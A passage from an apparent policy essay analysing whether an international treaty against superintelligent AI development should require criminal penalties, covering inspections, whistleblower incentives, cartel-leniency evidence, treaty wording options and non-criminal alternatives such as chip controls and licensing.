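Prosecutors might use developers' own warnings to prove recklessness. Scher and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. But the court would first have to decide that the conduct could cause near-extinction. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. That is alarming, but it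 falls short of the expert agreement a criminal court would want before sending someone to prison.

The International Criminal Court would be the obvious place for such a trial, and its statute gives officials no immunity, but the United States, China and Russia aren't members. The court can try their nationals for crimes on a member's territory, so it might have jurisdiction over work at an American company's data centre in Norway. But a new crime would apply only to members that had accepted the amendment creating it. The court also has no jurisdiction over a secret program inside the United States or China unless the UN Security Council refers the case, which either country could veto.

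The court also depends on governments to make arrests. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, and he stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August. The next year he visited Mongolia, another member of the court, which didn't arrest him. An international AI crime wouldn't stop a training run, but it might make a few leaders' travel more awkward and stigmatize the work, which could matter to scientists who care about their reputations.

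### Inspection, intelligence and action between states

Other governments would therefore have to find and stop a state-directed program themselves. The Soviet case suggests that they also need to be able to show their own compliance. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Zilinskas thinks the general in charge of the Soviet program probably told colleagues that the Americans had just moved the work to companies and universities. Without inspections, anyone on the General Staff who doubted him would have found that claim hard to disprove.

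MIRI's draft would put inspectors or monitoring equipment in data centres. Under Article VII, however, sensitive sites, where a state would most likely hide a program, could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues think militaries and intelligence agencies might not want any monitoring, and that lighter rules would make the agreement easier to accept. They say activity at these sites would still need to be verified, but their draft doesn't settle the details.

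Article X allows a challenge inspection when there is credible information about a hidden site. The host country must open the site within 24 hours of the request, and until then officials can watch it and search departing vehicles. Thousands of chips would be hard to remove in that time, though the staff could delete a model's files. But an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this would let either of them veto an inspection of its own army's data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

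The draft relies heavily on American and Chinese intelligence to fill this gap. Each country would run its own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body learned, unfiltered. Satellites might spot a large data centre's power lines and cooling equipment, but not what its chips were computing, and Scher and colleagues accept that spying on work inside military facilities may not be feasible. Detection would then depend on insiders, as it did with Biopreparat.

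If a government is caught running a prohibited program, Article XII lets other members take "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, they should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The actions must be necessary and proportionate and end once the threat is gone, and the Executive Council would review them afterwards. *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website has almost the same text. Neither version requires anyone to identify a guilty person, so members could act before prosecutors had established what the researcher knew.

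Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The governments that used force were much stronger than their targets, and neither target had nuclear weapons. The United States and China could each answer an air strike with nuclear missiles. Members would promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocation, but a government that had already broken the treaty to build ASI in secret might not keep that promise either. If one of the two caught the other cheating, it would more likely impose sanctions, try sabotage and restart its own program. The threat of a restart would deter a government that feared the technology or feared losing the race, but not one that thought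 its secret lead was large enough to win.

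## Would criminal liability help or hinder insiders who could report violations?

A duty to criminalize prohibited AI development would make reporting more dangerous for insiders who took part in it. A researcher who falsified a declaration to hide an executive's training run could tell inspectors more about the run than almost anyone else, but he could go to prison for what he told them. Scher and colleagues write that those "involved in secret violations" may themselves fear ASI, and they want to make it safer and easier for these people to report.

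Criminal liability would probably help insiders who took no part in a violation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. If oversized training runs were a crime, an accountant who noticed a suspicious electricity bill would have a crime to report. But a broad offence would leave fewer insiders who, like her, could report without implicating themselves. If it covered the engineer who kept the cluster running, for example, he would be a suspect as well as a witness.

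### Two colleagues with a secret

Suppose the researcher and a colleague both helped to hide the run, and each would get five years in prison if convicted. If both stay silent, inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the run, so each man's expected sentence is half a year. If either reports it, prosecutors convict everyone who lacks immunity. Whoever reports also loses his job and some friends, which he considers as bad as a year in prison. The table shows the researcher's expected loss under these invented numbers, measured in years of prison.

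| Researcher's choice | Colleague stays silent | Colleague reports |
|---|---|---|
| No immunity: stay silent | 0.5 | 5 |
| No immunity: report | 6 | 6 |
| Immunity for the first to report: stay silent | 0.5 | 5 |
| Immunity for the first to report: report | 1 | 3.5 |

Without immunity, the researcher should stay silent whatever his colleague does. With immunity, his best choice depends on how likely he thinks his colleague is to report. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so the researcher expects 2.5 years in prison on top of the year he loses by reporting. He should report if he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that his colleague will. The colleague can make the same calculation, so a rumour might lead both of them to report to the inspectors.

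Two people who trusted each other completely would still keep quiet, because they would expect to lose half a year by staying silent and a full year by reporting. Better inspections could change that. If inspectors had more than a 20% chance of finding the run by themselves, the expected loss from silence would exceed a year, and the researcher should report even if he was sure his colleague would keep quiet. Protecting his job would also help, because he would lose less by reporting.

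Now suppose the insider's conscience also matters to him, and he would accept up to two years in prison to expose the run. If he faced no criminal charge, he would lose the equivalent of only one year by reporting, so he would report. With a five-year sentence and no immunity, reporting would leave him four years worse off on balance, so the criminal law would keep him silent even though he wanted to talk.

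### What leniency did to cartels

The best evidence on immunity comes from price-fixing enforcement. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has offered automatic immunity to the first company that confesses to a cartel before an investigation starts, if it meets certain conditions. The immunity also covers employees who admit their part and cooperate.

The effect of this policy is as hard to measure as the effect of prison terms, because undiscovered cartels don't appear in the data (Harrington and Chang 2009, *Birth and Death of Cartels*).

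Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to get around this by using timing. He modeled how cartels form and collapse, and compared the model's predictions with all the charges US authorities brought over 20 years. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump soon after the policy changes. If it also deters people from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. An agency that used to find 10 cartels a year might find 15 just after the change and 8 a few years later.

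The pattern around the 1993 reform was consistent with both effects, which is encouraging. But Miller inferred the number of hidden cartels from a model, and the United States was also toughening its cartel enforcement in other ways.

Later evidence on leniency is mixed. Harrington and Chang proposed judging leniency programs by how long discovered cartels had lasted. An effective program should break up the least stable cartels at once, so those that the authorities find soon afterwards should be unusually long-lived. Some later tests fit this prediction, but Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 program made collusion harder. His data ended in 2003, however, soon after the Commission substantially revised the program. In laboratory experiments, where researchers can see every cartel, leniency generally leads to fewer cartels and more reports. In some experiments,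 though, the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimate that 80–90% of American leniency applications arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Leniency may therefore help prosecutors complete cases more than it helps them discover new ones. When a training run lasts three months, the first report matters more than later help with the prosecution.

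The cartel analogy is also imperfect because cartel members are rival companies that may be happy to see each other punished. The people hiding a training run usually work for the same employer and may be friends. A researcher who reports them also has no company to help negotiate with prosecutors.

### Bradley Birkenfeld

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American private banker in Geneva for the Swiss bank UBS, was in roughly that position. He helped wealthy Americans hide money from the tax authorities. According to The New York Times' *I.R.S. Awards $104 Million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a Whistle-Blower* (2012), he said he learned in 2005 that the bank's advice to clients was illegal and complained to its compliance office, which did nothing.

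In 2007 he went to the Justice Department. According to the National Whistleblower Center, the lead prosecutor later said the government would probably never have discovered the fraud without him. UBS paid $780 million to avoid prosecution and agreed to hand over the names of 4,450 American clients.

Birkenfeld pleaded guilty in June 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States. He had helped a billionaire property developer, Igor Olenicoff, evade $7.2 million in taxes. Prosecutors said he had at first hidden his own misconduct in the hope of a reward. They asked for two and a half years in prison, but the judge gave him 40 months, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-UBS banker gets more than three years in prison*. A letter on his behalf, published by the National Whistleblower Center (2019), disputes the prosecutor's account of what Birkenfeld withheld about Olenicoff.

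Bradley Birkenfeld entered prison in January 2010 and left in August 2012. A month later, the tax authorities paid him $104 million for information they called "exceptional in both its breadth and depth", as the Los Angeles Times' *IRS awards UBS whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million* (2012) reports.

Each agency's decision makes some sense by itself. The tax authorities were paying for useful information, while prosecutors wanted to punish a man who they thought had disclosed other people's crimes but not his own. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Banker Sentenced to 40 Months*, an official told others with hidden accounts to "come in and completely come clean". But a banker reading the news in 2009 would have seen that the man who exposed the scheme was going to prison. The reward came three years later, too late to reassure other bankers at the time. An AI researcher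 has even more reason to worry if one agency takes his report and another decides whether to charge him.

### MIRI's whistleblower article

Article X of MIRI's draft contains the broadest promises to insiders. It covers anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a member state credible information about a past, attempted or planned violation. The listed violations include hidden chips, prohibited training and false declarations. Employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials qualify, as do relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk.

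States must prevent retaliation against these people, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment and "civil or criminal actions". Any nondisclosure or non-disparagement terms that would stop them from reporting are void. They can report anonymously, and states must offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe transit. A state that mistreats them violates the agreement. *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has nearly the same protections.

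Neither version clearly protects the researcher who helped hide the run. The ban on criminal actions appears in a list of kinds of retaliation, so a prosecutor could argue that she is charging him for the false declaration he filed in March, not for the report he made in June. His lawyer could reply that Article X forbids any criminal action against a covered whistleblower, and that Scher and colleagues' notes show they wanted to hear from participants. The prosecutor probably has the better argument on the text alone, because Article IX requires states to penalize restricted research and makes no exception for those who confess.

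But the lawyer's reading could be abused. If every report brought immunity, the executive could order the run, wait until inspectors were about to arrive, and then report it herself. A court might decide that she hadn't acted in good faith, but the draft doesn't define "good faith".

The whistleblower protections also don't cover a researcher who goes to a newspaper, because he must inform the coalition or a member state. The clause voiding secrecy contracts doesn't mention official secrets laws like the one Russia used against Mirzayanov, so a government scientist would have to rely on the general ban on prosecuting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but worry that states may see this as paying citizens to defect.

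Criminalization could weaken the promise of asylum. Scher and colleagues suggest the 1951 Refugee Convention as a possible framework, but admit it may need amending. The convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to think they committed a serious non-political crime before they arrived. If every member state made prohibited development a serious crime, a participant who escaped with the evidence might not qualify as a refugee. Under an extradite-or-prosecute duty, the country that took him in might have to put him on trial.

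A report also has to be investigated to be useful, and the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection prompted by a report about its own project. The website version removes that veto by requiring only a majority of the Executive Council.

### Answering an inspector's questions

The researcher might not have to volunteer anything, because inspectors could interview him under Article IX. If they routinely interviewed everyone in his field, an informant wouldn't stand out. But Scher and colleagues' version lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so he might have to describe a government project in front of a government official. *Article IX* on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies doesn't mention such oversight.

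Neither version specifies whether an insider may refuse to answer or whether prosecutors may use his answers. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives anyone charged with a crime the right not to testify against himself. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets a witness refuse to answer an official's question if the answer could help convict him. If breaking the research rules led only to a fine or a lost licence, the insider would have much weaker grounds for silence, though European courts treat some heavy fines as criminal. Making the conduct a crime therefore gives him a reason to stay silent, and often the right to do so.

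States can force people to answer questions if they limit how the answers can be used. British inspectors questioned Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of Guinness, under a law that let courts punish him for refusing. Prosecutors then read his answers to the jury at his fraud trial. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this use of his answers made the trial unfair. American authorities can compel a witness to talk if they promise not to use his answers, or any evidence derived from them, against him.

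That promise can ruin a later prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under such a promise. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990, partly because prosecutors hadn't shown that the witnesses at his trial were unaffected by his testimony.

Under a treaty, insiders could also face prosecution abroad. In *United States v. Balsys* (1998), the Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution doesn't entitle a witness to stay silent. But it suggested that it might decide differently if countries had passed similar criminal laws against international offences and the United States was granting immunity at home to collect evidence for other countries' prosecutors. A treaty duty to criminalize, combined with interviews by American and Chinese officials, might come quite close to meeting those conditions.

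### What protects AI employees now

No single federal law protects all American whistleblowers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, government employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but laws for private companies generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only people who report a breach of law, though New York's is an exception.

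California's 2025 frontier-AI law, SB 53, protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The safety protections apply to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover the researcher who ran the training.

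If a treaty ban were written into American law, an employee in California who reported a suspected violation would be protected even if the ban weren't criminal, because the state's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected breaches of any state or federal law. But some federal protections depend on a crime. Retaliating against someone for giving police truthful information about a federal offence can bring up to ten years in prison. A 2020 law protects employees who report criminal price-fixing but not purely civil antitrust violations, and it excludes anyone who planned and initiated the crime.

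Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect warnings about substantial and specific dangers even if nobody had broken a law. It would also cover former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. The bill deals with retaliation at work, so it wouldn't stop a prosecutor from charging an employee who took part in the violation they reported.

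The EU's protection for whistleblowers depends on a breach of law. Its 2019 directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, so the directive would protect an engineer who reported a failure to notify. It probably wouldn't protect one who reported the executive's run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because the AI Act doesn't ban training at that size.

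If member states put the treaty's crimes only into their national criminal codes, the directive still wouldn't cover reports about them, though a state could extend its own whistleblower law to do so. The directive also protects people from liability for reporting a violation, but not for taking part in it. An engineer in Munich who reported the run after helping to hide it might keep his job and still stand trial.

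## How could the clause be written to keep the benefits and limit the harms?

A treaty can require criminal laws against some violations and let each government decide about the rest. The United Nations (2003) did this in its Convention against Corruption. Each member "shall adopt" a crime of bribing its own officials, but only "shall consider adopting" a crime of illicit enrichment, in which an official becomes much richer than her lawful income can explain. Gallo, in a paper on the convention's structure, reads the first phrase as an obligation to legislate and the second as a request to make a genuine effort. Some governments thought that punishing unexplained wealth conflicted with the presumption of innocence. They could join without creating that crime, and the convention now has more than 190 parties.

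An AI treaty could require states to criminalize oversized training runs and false declarations ("shall adopt"), but only to consider criminalizing restricted research ("shall consider adopting"). A researcher might then avoid extradition by living in a country that hadn't made restricted research a crime.

Small differences in the wording on penalties matter too. The EU AI Act and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention both require "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, but only the OECD convention requires them to be criminal. It also requires each country's penalties for bribing foreign officials to be comparable to its penalties for bribing its own officials, so the negotiators didn't have to agree on a prison term. An AI treaty could similarly tie its penalties to each country's penalties for illegal weapons exports, although a country that punishes those exports lightly would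 then do the same for prohibited AI development.

The terrorism conventions are the obvious source for an extradite-or-prosecute duty, but negotiators shouldn't copy all their exceptions. The 1997 convention on terrorist bombings generally doesn't apply if the crime took place in one country, the suspect and victims are its nationals, and the suspect is still there. It also exempts armed forces carrying out their official duties. With similar exceptions, an AI treaty might not cover any army laboratory, or an American executive who trained an illegal model in Texas and stayed in the country.

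### The Harvard–Sussex draft

*A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues, 1998), the Harvard–Sussex Program's proposal, left out both exceptions. It would punish anyone who "knowingly" developed, made, kept or used these weapons, built a factory for them, or ordered or helped someone else to do so. Its extradite-or-prosecute duty is as strict as the one in the Hague hijacking convention. An official position, a superior's order or permission under the defendant's own country's law would not be a defence. If an AI treaty copied these rules, the secret decree that exempted the defence minister's training run would not be a defence in another member's courts.

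The accused could still argue that she "reasonably believed" her conduct wasn't prohibited. This defence would protect an engineer whose employer showed him a forged permit, but it might also protect everyone in a government program whose lawyers had written a memo saying the work was legal. According to notes from the *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), one participant warned that the defence would be hard to reconcile with the ban on pleading superior orders. An AI treaty could limit the defence to mistaken beliefs based on what looked like a permit from the treaty body, so a memo from the accused's own government would not be enough.

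Meselson and Robinson (2003), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, report that the Netherlands presented the draft to an EU working group in January 2002. Britain said later that year that it was ready to see the idea taken forward. Meselson and Robinson hoped that a group of states would sponsor the draft at the UN, where they thought negotiators might agree on a text within a year. The program had the draft republished in 2011, according to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*, but it is still a proposal.

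The reasons it failed are poorly documented. People at the 1998 workshop foresaw several obstacles, including governments' fatigue with new treaties and developing countries' resentment of rules made in the West. The UN's legal committee was busy with terrorism treaties, and the draft needed a government or campaign group to champion it. OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) warned of a rival effort to criminalize only the use of biological weapons, and only with "lethal intent". Resolution 1540 probably made the draft less urgent in 2004, because it required states to pass laws against private actors and didn't need a new treaty to do so.

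The workshop objection most relevant to AI was that the draft would let a nuclear-armed state try a chemist from a country without nuclear weapons, but wouldn't let that country try the people who maintained the nuclear-armed state's bombs. An AI treaty would look equally unfair if the United States and China kept the large models they had already trained while researchers elsewhere faced prison for trying to match them. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which might make the arrangement easier to accept.

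Meselson and Robinson's estimate of a year also looks optimistic. The International Law Commission finished its draft articles on crimes against humanity in 2019. The General Assembly did not decide to call a treaty conference until December 2024, according to ABILA (2026), the American branch of an association of international lawyers. The conference is not due until 2028. If negotiators want to make prohibited AI development a crime, they should do so in the main treaty instead of promising a second one.

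### Three versions and five cases

The three clauses below are constructions for comparison, not proposals from any government.

- *Open version:* Each member shall ban training above the limit and prohibited research, and shall enforce the bans with penalties of its choice.
- *Narrow version:* Each member shall make it a crime, punishable by prison, knowingly to order, carry out or substantially assist training above the limit. It shall do the same for false declarations, hiding chips or training from inspectors, and obstructing an inspection. These crimes apply to officials, and members shall extradite suspects or submit their cases to prosecutors. Each member chooses its own penalties for prohibited research.
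- *Broad version:* This adds a duty to make it a crime knowingly to conduct or publish prohibited research.

The open version is close to the proposals by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. The table shows how each clause would treat five people or organizations whose conduct takes place in a member state.

| Case | Open version | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive orders a banned run | Perhaps only a fine for her company | Crime | Crime |
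| Engineer starts the run on her orders | Depends on national law | Crime if he knew its size, unless he reasonably thought it was approved | Same, plus any banned research he did for it |
| Student publishes an efficiency method | Depends on national law | Treaty requires no crime | Crime if the method is banned and she knew what it did |
| Cloud manager falsifies records | Often a crime already, but perhaps only a fine | Crime if he knew they were false | Same |
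| Government laboratory does the training | State breaks the treaty, but its staff are probably safe | Crime on paper, with a trial likely only abroad or under a later government | Same, plus scientists who did only research |

The engineer is a hard case because many people contribute to a training run. Crawford and colleagues' introduction describes the offence as giving "substantial assistance", but the article itself covers help given "in any way". For AI, "in any way" could cover a technician who replaced a broken fan in the data centre. The narrow version therefore uses "substantially", though courts would still have to decide whether that covers the person who ordered the chips. An engineer who launched the run and knew its size would be guilty even if he would have lost his job for refusing, but a judge could consider that pressure at sentencing.

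The student's case is harder. As a participant in the 1998 workshop pointed out, "knowingly" normally means that people know what they are doing, not that they know it is illegal. The student knows how much computation her method saves, so if a court later calls that saving "dramatic", she has committed the crime under the broad version. The reasonable-belief defence would probably clear her, but only after an arrest and perhaps a trial.

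She isn't completely safe under the other two versions either. They only set a minimum, so a government could still send her to prison under its own law. To protect her, the treaty would also need to limit what governments can punish, for example with a rule that nobody may go to prison for publishing research unless the authorities had first told them in writing that it was banned. Governments may resist this limit on their own criminal law. They might more easily accept a rule that no member has to extradite anyone for a crime the treaty doesn't list.

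The cloud manager may be guilty even if the customer's training would have been legal. For example, a customer wants to train a model with 4 × 10²² operations, which needs approval under the MIRI draft. The manager divides the records among five accounts so that each shows 8 × 10²¹ operations, just below the level that triggers monitoring. To be guilty, he must know that the treaty requires the records and that they are false, but he doesn't need to know what the customer is training. Because inspectors can't do their job without reliable records, a prison sentence for the manager could be justified, though it might seem harsh if the customer had only forgotten to seek approval.

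For the government laboratory, the versions differ mainly in what happens abroad. The narrow and broad versions give a foreign prosecutor an agreed crime to charge, which the open version does not, and they weaken a claim of immunity because they expressly cover officials. The home state could still hold what people at the workshop called a "friendly prosecution", in which it tries its own scientist, gives him a suspended sentence, and claims that nobody may try him again. The treaty could let other members ignore a trial held to shield the accused, as the International Criminal Court's statute does.

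In these five cases, the student is the main person covered only by the broad version, and drafters have little reason to imprison students. But the choice of cases slightly favours the narrow version, because it leaves out a company scientist who spends two years deliberately working out how to train ASI on a few hidden chips. The narrow version would require states to punish her for hiding the chips if inspectors were entitled to know about them. If she used too few chips to have to register them, it would not require states to make what she did a crime.

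### Protecting people who act in good faith

Anyone unsure whether an experiment was legal could ask a national agency for an advance ruling, which would bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department gives companies similar opinions on whether their plans would break the law against foreign bribery. It must answer within 30 days of a complete request, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is legal, which prosecutors can try to rebut. The department published no such opinions between late 2014 and August 2020, perhaps because few companies want to tell prosecutors about a doubtful deal.

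AI researchers might be just as reluctant, and the agency would need experts who are in short supply. If 3,500 researchers a year asked for rulings and each request took three working days, the agency would need about 48 full-time reviewers. Cautious reviewers might also refuse anything unusual. A ruling in one country would not protect a researcher who travelled to another unless members agreed to respect each other's rulings. If they did, a lenient government could approve almost anything. The treaty could let the treaty body cancel a bad ruling, but only for future work.

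Accidental discoveries need a different protection, because the researcher doesn't know in advance what to ask. Article IX of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website calls for secure reporting channels but doesn't explicitly protect people who use them from prosecution. A safe harbour could provide that a researcher commits no crime if she reports the discovery within 14 days of understanding it, stops the work and tells nobody else.

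American pilots have had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, unless the incident involved a crime or an accident. In AI, someone might do banned research deliberately and claim it was unintentional when inspectors arrived, so the safe harbour should apply only to reports made before an investigation begins. A larger problem is that the treaty body's research division, which receives the reports under Article IX, would collect details of dangerous training methods that spies would want to read.

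Safety researchers who deliberately create a dangerous AI ability in order to study it would need permission in advance, as in Britain's planned defence for people who test image models. This would shut out unapproved researchers, who might find problems that a company had missed.

A delay before new bans carry criminal penalties would help people whose lawful work became illegal. When the treaty body added a research category to the ban, member states could apply licence conditions at once and prison terms after six months. But someone who disagreed with the new ban could publish the method during those six months and risk only a fine. Negotiators could set a shorter delay for publishing than for work inside a laboratory.

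Governments could also require a senior official to approve each prosecution. In England and Wales, nobody can face charges for developing or using chemical weapons without the attorney general's consent. A check like this might have prevented the case against Carol Anne Bond. But the attorney general is a government minister and may protect a company the government likes. Central control doesn't always prevent bias either, since the China Initiative came from the Justice Department's headquarters. An independent official who had to give written reasons for refusing a case would be better, particularly if other treaty members could read the reasons.

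Published enforcement data would let outsiders check for favouritism. The draft by Crawford and colleagues would require states to report the outcome of every prosecution to the UN secretary-general, who would inform the other members. An AI treaty should also require states to count the cases that prosecutors dropped, because the OECD bribery record shows how easily a good law can go unused. If small companies held 30% of AI licences but faced nine of a country's 12 prosecutions, reviewers should ask why. A result that lopsided would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, though small companies might break the rules more often. In a country with two AI companies, however, the figures could identify a suspect before trial, and violators might learn from detailed reports what inspectors notice.

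### What governments could do without prison

Control of chips is the most useful alternative because it can stop a training run before it finishes. Miotti's draft would have states develop and regularly test emergency plans for halting a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to help show what the chips are doing. An inspector who can have a data centre's power cut off doesn't have to prove what the executive knew. Even if the executive had declared the oversized run honestly and refused to cancel it, the authorities could stop it without sending her to prison. But these controls would do little about research that needs only a few chips, or about a government that controls the power supply.

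Licensing is better suited to carelessness. If abandoned attempts pushed a training run just over the limit, as in the earlier example, a regulator could make the company delete the model and suspend its licence for a month. It could treat late chip registrations and controlled research without proper monitoring the same way. A university that published a banned method could lose its permission to do controlled research, which would probably be enough in the student's case. However, the threat of losing a licence would not deter someone who never applied for one.

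Fines based on turnover are a stronger deterrent for established companies than for start-ups. Under the EU AI Act's 7% maximum, a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could pay €3.5 billion. For small companies, the Act caps the fine at 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is lower. A start-up with 200 employees, €20 million in turnover and €2 billion from investors might pay no more than €1.4 million for a banned practice. A treaty could base fines on the cost of the training run or the money a company had raised, which would give investors a reason to ask how their money was being used.

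If an executive is banned from running a company, her company can't take the penalty for her. British courts can impose such a ban for up to 15 years, in some cases without a criminal conviction. This could be a serious penalty for an executive who ignored warnings about the size of a training run but didn't know it was illegal. But a founder might still control the company through her shares or a loyal replacement. In Britain, she can be imprisoned for up to two years if she breaks the ban, so even this alternative depends partly on criminal law.

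If a company were dissolved, a competitor could hire its employees and buy its chips and models, so a court would have to take custody of the chips and model files. Dissolution makes most sense for a company that exists mainly to do banned work.

Deliberate deception is the hardest violation to handle without prison, because a regulator can't suspend a licence over a training run it doesn't know about, and inspectors can't cut the power to a building that isn't on their register. The researcher who reported a tenth of the run's true size and the cloud manager who split the records could each stop the authorities from using these tools in time.
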